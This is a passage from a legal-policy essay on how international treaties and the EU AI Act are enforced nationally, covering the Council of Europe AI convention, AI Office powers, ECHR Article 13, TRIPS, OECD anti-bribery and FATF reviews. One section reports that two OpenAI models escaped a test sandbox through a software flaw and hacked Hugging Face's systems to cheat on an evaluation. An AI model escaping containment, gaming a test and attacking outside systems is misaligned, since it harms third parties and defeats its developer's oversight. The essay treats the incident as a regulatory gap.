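The convention contains very little on the safety of frontier models, and does not mention them or general-purpose AI by name. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability, and does not require developers to report incidents, protect their models from theft or give independent evaluators access. Under Article 12, parties take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and these "could include" security requirements. The most relevant clause may be Article 25(2), under which governments exchange information,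 again only "as appropriate", about serious risks, including those that emerge in research or in private companies.

These gaps follow largely from the Council of Europe's mandate, which is human rights rather than product safety. A disaster that killed people would engage the right to life, so a government could cite Article 16 as grounds for a strict testing law, but it could also easily explain not passing one.

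### Oversight and reporting

Article 26 is the firmest part of the convention. Each party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it is independent and impartial and has "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". This requirement addresses one of the most common ways to hollow out a commitment, which is to give the regulator too few resources. The body can be an existing institution, such as a data protection authority. However, it oversees the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", meaning as each country has implemented them, so a well-funded body might have only a voluntary code to supervise.

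International supervision is lighter. Under Article 24, a party must report on its implementation within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives that can make recommendations. The convention has no independent committee like the one under the Aarhus Convention and no procedure for complaints from the public. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

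The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. A federal government that makes this reservation must still apply the convention itself. Where its regions have jurisdiction and no constitutional duty to legislate, however, it only has to send them the provisions with a "favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. This could matter in the United States and Canada, where states and provinces control large areas of law.

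The Conference's voting rules are still undecided. In its decision on ratification, the Council of the European Union said the EU should aim for 27 votes, one for each member state. If every current signatory joined and each of the others had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes. Under simple majority voting, it could then block any recommendation about its own conduct. The parties have to agree on the rules by consensus, so the others can refuse to give the EU 27 votes. If they do, the Commission is supposed to propose that the EU's member states join the convention too.

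### The effect of EU ratification

The European Parliament consented to the convention in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under the EU treaties, an agreement the EU concludes binds its institutions and its member states. The Court of Justice held in *Haegeman* (1974) that such an agreement becomes an integral part of EU law when it enters into force. The AI convention will therefore bind all 27 member states, although none has ratified it.

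The convention will also rank above ordinary EU legislation, so judges will have to interpret the AI Act consistently with it as far as they can. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to carry out such an agreement in areas within the EU's powers. It won such a case against France in 2004 over a protocol on pollution of the Mediterranean.

No court has decided whether equivalence and effectiveness will govern national procedure under the convention, but the Aarhus cases suggest that they will. In *Slovak Brown Bear*, the Court of Justice applied both principles to a treaty clause that lacked direct effect. The argument is in one respect easier to make for the AI convention. Unlike with the Aarhus Convention, the EU has claimed exclusive competence and decided to implement the text "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, so a member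 state could hardly claim that the subject was a purely national matter.

In another respect, the argument is harder, because Article 14 openly defers to domestic law and probably none of the convention's clauses is precise enough to have direct effect. A claimant would do better to rely on the AI Act or the GDPR, to which the two principles already apply, and cite the convention to support a generous interpretation. National security would probably still not be covered. In its decision, the Council describes it as each member state's sole responsibility and tells the Commission not to discuss national security uses of AI at the Conference.

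### Whether flexibility was worth the price

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts with the final text and found that the negotiators had weakened its protections, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy regulator, warned in March 2024 that the convention's general and largely declaratory provisions would lead states to apply it differently.

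Critics also objected to the process. According to the explanatory report, 68 civil society and industry representatives were observers. But the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, complained in January 2023 that the negotiators had excluded such groups from the drafting sessions. Those sessions were confidential, and Stoyanova found nothing in the public records of the plenary meetings about what individual states had wanted, so voters cannot easily tell whether their government weakened the text.

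The case for flexibility dates from a feasibility study that a Council of Europe committee published in 2020. It argued that detailed obligations might be premature, that rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and that more states would agree to be bound by broad principles. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) likewise presents the freedom to design national measures as a merit. Stoyanova herself denies that abstract obligations must be weak, because the convention requires consistency with human rights law, which courts can develop case by case. Her argument is reasonable for Europe, where an international court develops that law, but less so for parties elsewhere.

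The signatures partly support the negotiators' choice of flexible wording, since the United States, Japan, Israel and Uruguay would probably not have signed a copy of the AI Act. But more than two years after the convention opened for signature, only two parties had ratified it, so the wording has attracted many more signatures than binding commitments so far. More ratifications could still follow. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention took four years to enter into force, and 55 states eventually ratified it.

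The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, which could include frontier AI. Amending the convention requires every party's acceptance, so stricter rules would have a better chance in a separate protocol that binds only the states that join it.

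## Enforcement of the EU AI Act

The EU has said it will carry out the Council of Europe's convention through its AI Act, a regulation it adopted in 2024 and is phasing in until 2028. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid arrangement in which the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the products companies build with those models.

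| Rules | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office (part of the Commission) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | National authorities, or the AI Office for some large providers | €35 million or 7% | February 2025 |
| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | Same | €15 million or 3% | August 2026 |
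| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Same | €15 million or 3% | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The maximum fine is normally a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company that runs a social scoring scheme is more than twice the maximum for a developer that ignores the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

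### The AI Office's powers

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main risks as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

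Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary
- require a developer to fix a breach, reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market
- fine a developer that breaks the rules or does not cooperate

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) calls these powers significant. A developer can be fined just for refusing an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). However, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

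The Commission first used the new powers within a month. On 1 September it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency.

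The AI Office has few people to read the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that put the AI safety unit at about 40. That is little more than one person per company that received a request, although other units share the work.

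In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to require "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who write the EU's budget can still decide what is adequate. The amendment also lets the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. This may help later, but it cannot pay for staff before the first case succeeds.

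### Why the Commission supervises frontier models

A frontier model is the same product in all 27 member states, and only a few companies make such models, so it would be wasteful for each country to hire its own specialists to test them. The Act's preamble gives this reason for central supervision, citing expertise and synergies at EU level.

The EU could have put one national authority in charge of each company, as it did in data protection. That would probably have made Ireland responsible for several of the largest American developers, after years of complaints about its handling of Meta. The EU did not repeat the data protection model for the companies where that model had caused the most trouble. However, it has never officially said that it distrusts national enforcement, and efficiency alone might justify its choice.

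The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), went further in the same direction by giving the AI Office exclusive power over AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can search business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. It has five years to impose fines, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends, so these cases avoid the problem of short national time limits that arose in *Taricco*.

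Member states kept control of some sensitive areas, and seem to have been more willing to give up supervision of American chatbots than of their own police forces' AI systems. The AI Office has exclusive power over systems built on a provider's own model, except for AI in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products such as medical devices, and systems that police forces, border authorities and banks provide.

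Centralisation also has risks. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises, it can only ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. National authorities cannot overrule a refusal, whereas in data protection they can do so through a vote of the European Data Protection Board. The Commission is also open to political pressure. Uuk's summary of the New York Times report attributes slow implementation of the Act partly to fears about Europe's competitiveness.

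The principles of equivalence and effectiveness also offer little help against the AI Office, because they restrict only national procedure. Members of the public must challenge its decisions in the EU's own courts, where they generally have to show that a decision addressed to someone else affects them directly and individually. Few people could show this for a decision about a frontier model used by millions.

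### National authorities a year late

Each member state had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market, and a notifying authority approves the bodies that certify some systems in advance. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national rules on penalties were due by the same date.

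Most governments were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that a majority were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tracked the appointments in more detail and found this on 17 June 2026:

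| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority named, or plans announced (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

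Even some of the nine had missed the deadline. Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, still had only draft legislation in June.

A country that has named an authority may still not be ready to enforce the Act. The Future of Life Institute counted Denmark as complete because of a law that took effect on the day of the deadline. But four days after the transparency rules began to apply, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not decided who would enforce them. The government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed at the March election. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, said someone who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

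The Act requires national authorities to have enough money, equipment and expert staff. States must report on these resources to the Commission every two years, but the Act does not require them to publish the reports, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an authority can do its job. Providing enough expert staff may be harder where many authorities share the work. Ireland has given market surveillance to 15 existing bodies, and the Dutch government has proposed ten. An existing body such as a medicines regulator knows its own field, but 15 bodies will struggle to each hire a team of AI specialists.

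National law also determines much of the penalty for a breach. Article 99 sets maximum fines but no minimum, and penalties may include warnings. It requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, the standard from the Greek maize case. Each state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a government could exempt its own welfare agency from fines.

The Commission has been slow to use infringement proceedings against late states. By 23 April 2026 it had announced no case over missing AI Act authorities, according to Machine Herald's *Only 8 of 27 EU Member States Are Ready to Enforce* (2026), an article written by an AI model. It has acted at different speeds on similar duties. About eight months after the Data Governance Act began to apply, it sent letters to 18 states for failing to appoint a coordinator, Agence Europe reported. Under the EU's deforestation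 law, states had to name authorities by 30 December 2023, but the Commission did not send letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland until November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). If it moved as slowly on the AI Act, it would send the first letters in mid-2028.

### Postponing the high-risk rules

Delays in setting up national authorities also became a reason to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act. These rules require providers to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow human oversight. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

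The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026. This is probably a mistake, since the regulation records Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

The preamble justifies the postponement by citing late technical standards and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities". Companies had a fair complaint about the standards, which are supposed to explain how to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

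The argument about national authorities is weaker. In *Emmott*, the Court of Justice tried to stop a state from benefiting from its own delay. With the AI Act, most member states missed a deadline and the EU relaxed the law partly for that reason, so people who had no part in the delay lost protection. If governments are late again in 2027, companies can make the same argument for another postponement.

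The delay will also have effects after 2027. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid redesigns, though most AI products change so often that few may keep it for long.

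Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed this problem instead of fixing it. Both criticisms could be right, because postponing the rules neither makes them easier to follow nor gives anyone the protection they promise.

### Complaints and explanations

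Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to investigate, decide or reply by a certain date. The Act also does not let people sue an authority that ignores them, whereas EU data protection law lets them do so after three months.

The doctrine on national procedure can fill part of this gap. If national law lets people challenge a product safety regulator that ignores a complaint, the principle of equivalence probably requires it to allow the same for complaints under the AI Act. If national law allows no such challenge, the complainant could invoke the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter, but would first have to show that the breach violated one of their own rights. Neither argument helps in a country where no authority exists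 to receive the complaint.

Complaining about frontier models is even harder. Under the Act's chapter on supervising them, only companies that build products with a model have a specific right to complain. A scientist who discovered that a model could help someone make a biological weapon could write to the AI Office, but would have no specific right to a decision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. A job applicant rejected with the help of hiring software could ask what role the software played and what the main reasons for the decision were. This would make discrimination easier to prove. The article has applied since August 2026, but the EU postponed the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk. A company can therefore argue that it does not have to give explanations until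 December 2027.

Data protection law already covers some of these cases. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result.

### Suing for damages

The AI Act does not give anyone a right to compensation, but the Court of Justice might still infer one, as it did from the EU's car approval rules in *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023). That case concerned a diesel car with software that reduced its emission controls. The rules did not mention compensation for buyers, but the Court held that they protected individual buyers as well as the public, so member states had to let a buyer claim damages from the manufacturer.

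A rejected job applicant could make a similar argument about the rules for hiring software, which exist partly to protect people like them. The argument would be harder to make about a developer's duty to manage systemic risk, because that duty protects society in general, like the air pollution limits in *JP*. Since 27 July 2026, consumer associations have also been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers, but consumers can get compensation only if EU or national law gives them a right to it.

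In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make ordinary negligence claims easier. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the harmful output. Governments and industry groups objected that the EU was already regulating AI heavily. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament now want to add liability rules to the AI Act.

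The new Product Liability Directive covers part of the same ground. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

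1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the judge presumes that the product was defective.
3. The judge also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. This could make breaches of the AI Act useful to claimants.
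4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. Without them, claimants would have to rely on *San Giorgio* and *Boiron*.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI can do. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. The rejected job applicant would generally get nothing for lost wages. A hospital that suffered an AI-assisted cyberattack could not sue under the directive, although an injured patient might. The withdrawn proposal would have covered companies and a wider range of losses where national law did. A manufacturer may also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect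 with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their developers often do not know what the models can do.

If a member state misses the December deadline, an injured person cannot invoke the directive against an AI company but could sue the state under *Francovich*. Their chances would be fairly good, since the directive is clearly meant to give rights to individuals.

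### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment to cheat on the evaluation OpenAI was running. Stan reports that they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

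The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI at the time, because its powers began the following month. The same incident might still fall outside the Act today, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape very well. According to Uuk, the New York Times called the incident a murky area for enforcement.

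The exclusion does not protect a developer that is testing a model already on sale. The duty to manage systemic risk also covers risks that arise from a model's development, so the AI Office could treat an escape as evidence that the developer had managed those risks badly. But this duty would probably not apply if the developer never released the model in the EU.

No improvement in national procedure, such as longer time limits, cheaper lawsuits or a better-staffed authority, would close this gap. The principles of equivalence and effectiveness protect rights that EU law has already given, and if the Act does not cover a test, it gives no right for a court to protect. Hugging Face could sue under ordinary national law, but not under the new Product Liability Directive, because it is a company.

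The exclusion makes sense for most research, because most tests are harmless and researchers could do little work if they had to satisfy a regulator before each experiment. For frontier models, though, testing can be one of the most dangerous stages, because developers deliberately probe for harmful abilities and may not yet have added all their safeguards. The EU could keep the exclusion for ordinary research and still require secure containment when companies test the most capable models, but only its legislature can make that change.

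## National enforcement duties in treaties outside the EU

The EU's legislature can amend the AI Act, and the Court of Justice can require a national judge to disregard a time limit. Most treaties have no such institutions. Several still contain their own versions of the equivalence and effectiveness requirements, and let an international tribunal or a group of other governments decide whether a state has met them.

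### Domestic law as an excuse

Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The rule has one narrow exception, which lets a state disown its consent to a treaty if giving it manifestly breached a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties.

Article 27 governs a state's obligations to other states. It does not require national judges to set aside a statute, and it does not give people harmed by a breach a legal claim. Judges get their authority from their own constitution, and if it ranks statutes above treaties, they must apply a conflicting statute even though this leaves the state in breach. The most they can usually do is interpret an ambiguous statute in line with the treaty.

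Even an explicit effectiveness clause may not change this. The consular treaty behind *Medellín* lets each state apply its own laws to the rights of detained foreigners, but those laws must give "full effect" to the purposes of the rights. Two German brothers on death row in Arizona complained about the lack of consular notice. American federal courts refused to hear the complaint because the brothers had not raised it earlier in the state courts, which they had not done because nobody had told them of the right. Arizona executed both men in 1999. In *LaGrand* (2001), the International Court of Justice held that applying the rule against late claims in these circumstances had breached the treaty.

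The US Supreme Court upheld the same kind of rule in *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006). It said it owed the International Court's interpretation only "respectful consideration", and noted that defendants lose even constitutional claims if they raise them too late. In EU terms, it treated equivalence as enough to answer a complaint about effectiveness. By then the United States had withdrawn from the protocol that let other countries bring such cases against it.

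### Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights has a court, in Strasbourg, and Article 13 sets a minimum for national remedies. Anyone with an arguable complaint that a state has violated their Convention rights must have an effective remedy before a national authority. The authority need not be a court, but it must be able to examine the complaint and grant suitable relief. Several imperfect remedies can be enough together. A remedy can be effective even if the claimant loses, but it has to work in practice as well as in law.

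*Smith and Grady v United Kingdom* (1999) concerned two people whom the Royal Air Force had discharged for being gay. English judges could ask only whether the policy was irrational, and they upheld it despite their doubts. The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 13 because the threshold for irrationality was so high that the judges could not really examine whether the discharges were justified. Comparing the case with other English claims would not have exposed this problem, since English judges applied much the same test to other public decisions.

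A year later, the Court expanded Article 13 because complaints about slow national courts were overwhelming it. In *Kudła v Poland* (2000), brought by a man whose fraud case had lasted more than nine years, it held that states must provide a domestic remedy for such delays. In 2001, Italy passed the Pinto law, which lets people apply to an appeal court for compensation.

The Pinto remedy soon developed delays like those in the courts it was meant to correct, and its awards could also be low. In *Scordino* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that an Italian award of €2,450 was about a tenth of what it would have granted. In *Gaglione* (2010), it ruled for 475 people who had waited between 9 and 49 months for Italy to pay their Pinto compensation. The court's guide *Article 13* (2026) lists an October 2026 judgment on whether the remedy works for slow tax cases.

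The European Court of Human Rights can declare a breach and award money, but it cannot annul a statute or tell a national judge how to rule. A committee of the member governments supervises how states carry out its judgments, and about 3,900 had not been fully implemented at the end of 2024. When a state does not cooperate, the Court has few options. By 2017 it had received more than 12,000 complaints that Ukraine was not paying what its own courts had ordered. The Court struck them out by ten votes to seven and left the problem to the committee.

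Critics mainly object that the Court relies too readily on remedies run by the state that caused the harm. Costas Paraskeva and Eleni Meleagrou argued in Strasbourg Observers in 2025 that the Court's acceptance of a Turkish property remedy in northern Cyprus had downgraded the rights of displaced Greek Cypriots. The judges disagree about how far to develop Article 13. *Setting the Scene*, the opening chapter of a book on the article, connects this disagreement to the Court's caseload and to calls for better domestic remedies. If the Court rejects a flawed national remedy, thousands of cases come back to Strasbourg, where they may wait just as long.

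### TRIPS and the 499 copies

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, has some of the most detailed enforcement rules in any treaty. National procedures must permit effective action against infringement and include remedies that deter it. The procedures must not be unnecessarily complicated or costly, or involve unreasonable time limits. Countries must also make it a crime to wilfully counterfeit trademarks or pirate copyrighted works "on a commercial scale".

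Only governments can bring a complaint. In 2007 the United States challenged Chinese criminal law, which generally made copying a crime only above certain thresholds, such as 500 copies, sales of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) or a profit of 20,000 yuan. A seller could therefore stock 499 pirated discs without risking prosecution under the copies threshold.

In its report, the WTO's *China* (2009), the panel accepted that the thresholds let some commercial activity go unpunished. But it held that "commercial scale" meant the usual size of commercial activity for a given product in a given market. The United States therefore had to prove that typical Chinese sellers of particular goods operated below the thresholds. The panel called the US evidence about the market "too little and too random". That evidence included a San Francisco newspaper article about a shopping mall with 30,000 stores, a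 consultancy's figures on retailers and a piece from Time magazine.

The United States won two smaller points. The panel ruled that China could not deny copyright to works merely because its censors had banned them, and that customs could not auction seized counterfeits after only removing the fake trademark. China amended both laws in 2010 but did not change the criminal thresholds. According to IP-Watch's *Parties accept WTO dispute settlement report on China IP protection* (2009), both governments said the panel had affirmed their positions.

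The American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards* criticises the test as hard for legislators to use, because a country would need a different threshold for every product, a single threshold low enough for all of them, or no numerical threshold. The paper also stresses that the panel found only that the United States had not proved its case, not that the thresholds were lawful. This leaves room for a better-prepared complaint.

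Article 41.5 may be a more serious obstacle to enforcement than any threshold. Under it, TRIPS does not oblige a country to divide resources in any particular way between enforcing intellectual property rights and enforcing the law in general. China cited the article to defend the thresholds. The panel called it important for the actual use of enforcement powers but did not need to apply it, because the panel was deciding only which acts China had to make criminal, not which ones it had to prosecute. The panel also interpreted the duty to give customs "authority" to destroy counterfeits as requiring only that customs have this power, whether or not they use it.

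A government could therefore pass a fully compliant statute, give it no investigators and cite Article 41.5 if anyone complained. ASIL thinks a complaint might still succeed against a country that never used a given enforcement power, though the evidence would be hard to collect. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since a poor country may need its police for violent crime more than for counterfeiting. The drafters could have protected that choice and still required a minimum level of enforcement.

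A country that loses a WTO dispute and does not comply may face trade sanctions, a stronger penalty than anything available to the Strasbourg court. But the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, and it now has no judges. A losing country can therefore stall a ruling by appealing. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators instead. In *China* (2025), such arbitrators ruled on an EU complaint that Chinese courts had forbidden patent owners to sue abroad. They held that a country may not frustrate other members' systems for enforcing patents, although TRIPS does not say so expressly.

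### Bribery and the BAE investigation

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires states to punish companies and individuals who bribe foreign officials. Its article on sanctions contains both EU principles. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the formula from the Greek maize case, and comparable to those for bribing the country's own officials. Time limits must leave enough time to investigate and prosecute.

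A government may want to protect a national company that wins contracts abroad through bribes. Neither principle covers this temptation directly, but Article 5 does. Prosecutors must not be influenced by "national economic interest", by the possible effect on relations with another state or by who the suspects are.

Britain tested this clause in December 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into Saudi contracts held by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer. Saudi representatives had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism and to cancel a fighter-jet purchase. The office's director, Robert Wardle, said he acted because of the danger to British lives, not because of trade.

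Two campaign groups challenged Wardle's decision, and the High Court ruled in April 2008 that he had unlawfully given in to a threat. The House of Lords reversed that ruling in July. Article 5 does not mention national security, but a threat to end security cooperation also concerns relations with another state, so it was arguable whether the article applied. The Lords did not settle that question. Wardle had tried to respect the convention, but he said he would have made the same decision even if it had breached Article 5. The Lords found that he had acted within his discretion under British law.

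The Lords' caution is understandable, since judges are badly placed to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack. But their decision leaves a gap in the convention that a foreign government can exploit by describing a commercial threat as a security one. In *Johnston* and *ZZ*, the Court of Justice at least required judges to examine the security reasons themselves.

The convention has no court of its own, so it relies on peer review through the OECD Working Group on Bribery, where other parties assess a country's laws and enforcement. The country under review can comment on its report but cannot veto it, and the group publishes every report. The group also follows up regularly. According to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025), it adopted a report on Belgium that March and asked for a written account, due in two years, of progress on all its recommendations.

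In October 2008 the group sharply criticised Britain for failing to modernise its bribery law, and warned that foreign business partners and development banks might need to take extra care with British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. The review probably contributed, though the scandal at home also pressured the government. Nobody reopened the Saudi investigation. In 2010 BAE settled with prosecutors without admitting bribery, paying $400 million in the United States and £30 million in Britain.

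The results vary greatly by country. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026) counts at least 752 individuals and 315 companies that the parties had sanctioned in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024. But 16 of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind in up to 25 years. Some of them may have few bribes to find because they have few exporters, but that is unlikely to explain all 16. New criminal sanctions against individuals also fell from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards.

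The United States, long the most active enforcer, has since shown how little the group can do about a powerful member. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the American foreign-bribery statute, partly because he thought enforcement was making American companies less competitive, a reason that is hard to reconcile with Article 5. Enforcement resumed in June under guidelines that gave weight to whether American companies had lost business to bribery. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports a guilty plea in a case whose corporate defendant had settled in 2012, so prosecutors have not stopped enforcing the statute.

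Countries still want to join the OECD anti-bribery pact. Ukraine completed its accession in December 2026 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*), and its foreign minister called this a milestone towards OECD membership. This desire to join gives the reviewers some leverage over candidates, but they lose it once a country is a member.

### Grading laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, has no treaty. It issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, which more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow. Evaluators, mostly officials from other countries, grade each country on whether its laws match the recommendations and, separately, on 11 practical results, such as whether banks report suspicious customers and whether courts convict money launderers.

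Countries scored much better on their laws than on how effective those laws were, so a review of statutes alone would have missed most of the problem. FATF (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. Yet 97 percent of the 120 countries evaluated had only low or moderate effectiveness in preventing money laundering by banks and other private businesses. About half had adequate rules for identifying the true owners of companies, but only 9 percent achieved substantial results in that area.

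The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list". The country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports on its progress at meetings held three times a year. Monaco agreed to such a plan in June 2024. By June 2026, according to the FATF's *grey list* (2026), it had given its financial intelligence unit and courts more resources and strengthened its penalties for money laundering. Inspectors still had to visit to confirm that the reforms were working and likely to last. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Monaco left the list in October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

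The FATF cannot impose fines, but banks and investors treat a listing as a warning, which puts pressure on the listed country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The FATF asks all countries to impose stricter checks or countermeasures on Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, which are on a separate "black list".

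Those measures also depend on national law. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British businesses must apply enhanced checks to customers established in black-listed countries. Until 30 June 2026, Britain applied the requirement to a wider group of high-risk countries. The British government weakened the consequences of a grey listing by narrowing the requirement, without any change in the FATF's rules.

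The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, passing laws to satisfy evaluators without attending to results. Its pressure is also unequal. Haiti has been on the grey list since 2021 and all its deadlines have expired, but being listed does not enable a country in a security crisis to build a financial police force. Russia was on neither the grey list nor the black list in 2026, although the FATF had suspended its membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. The members decide by consensus, so a country with influential allies among them has some protection.

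### Chemical weapons and a burned thumb

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to accept international inspections and to pass national laws. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all stockpiles that members had declared, but they cannot police what individuals do in 193 countries. Article VII therefore requires each member to make it a crime for people on its territory, and its own nationals abroad, to do what the convention forbids states to do. Each member must also set up a national authority and inform the OPCW of the measures it has taken.

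Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not pass the laws it requires. In 2003, six years after the convention took effect, only about a third had legislation covering all the main areas. The parties adopted an action plan with a 2005 deadline, and the OPCW offered model laws and legal help. By the late 2010s the share had risen to about three-fifths, while roughly a fifth had no implementing legislation. Most of those without it had little chemical industry, so neglect is a likelier explanation than evasion. These figures count only statutes, and the OPCW, unlike the FATF, does not grade how well each country enforces them.

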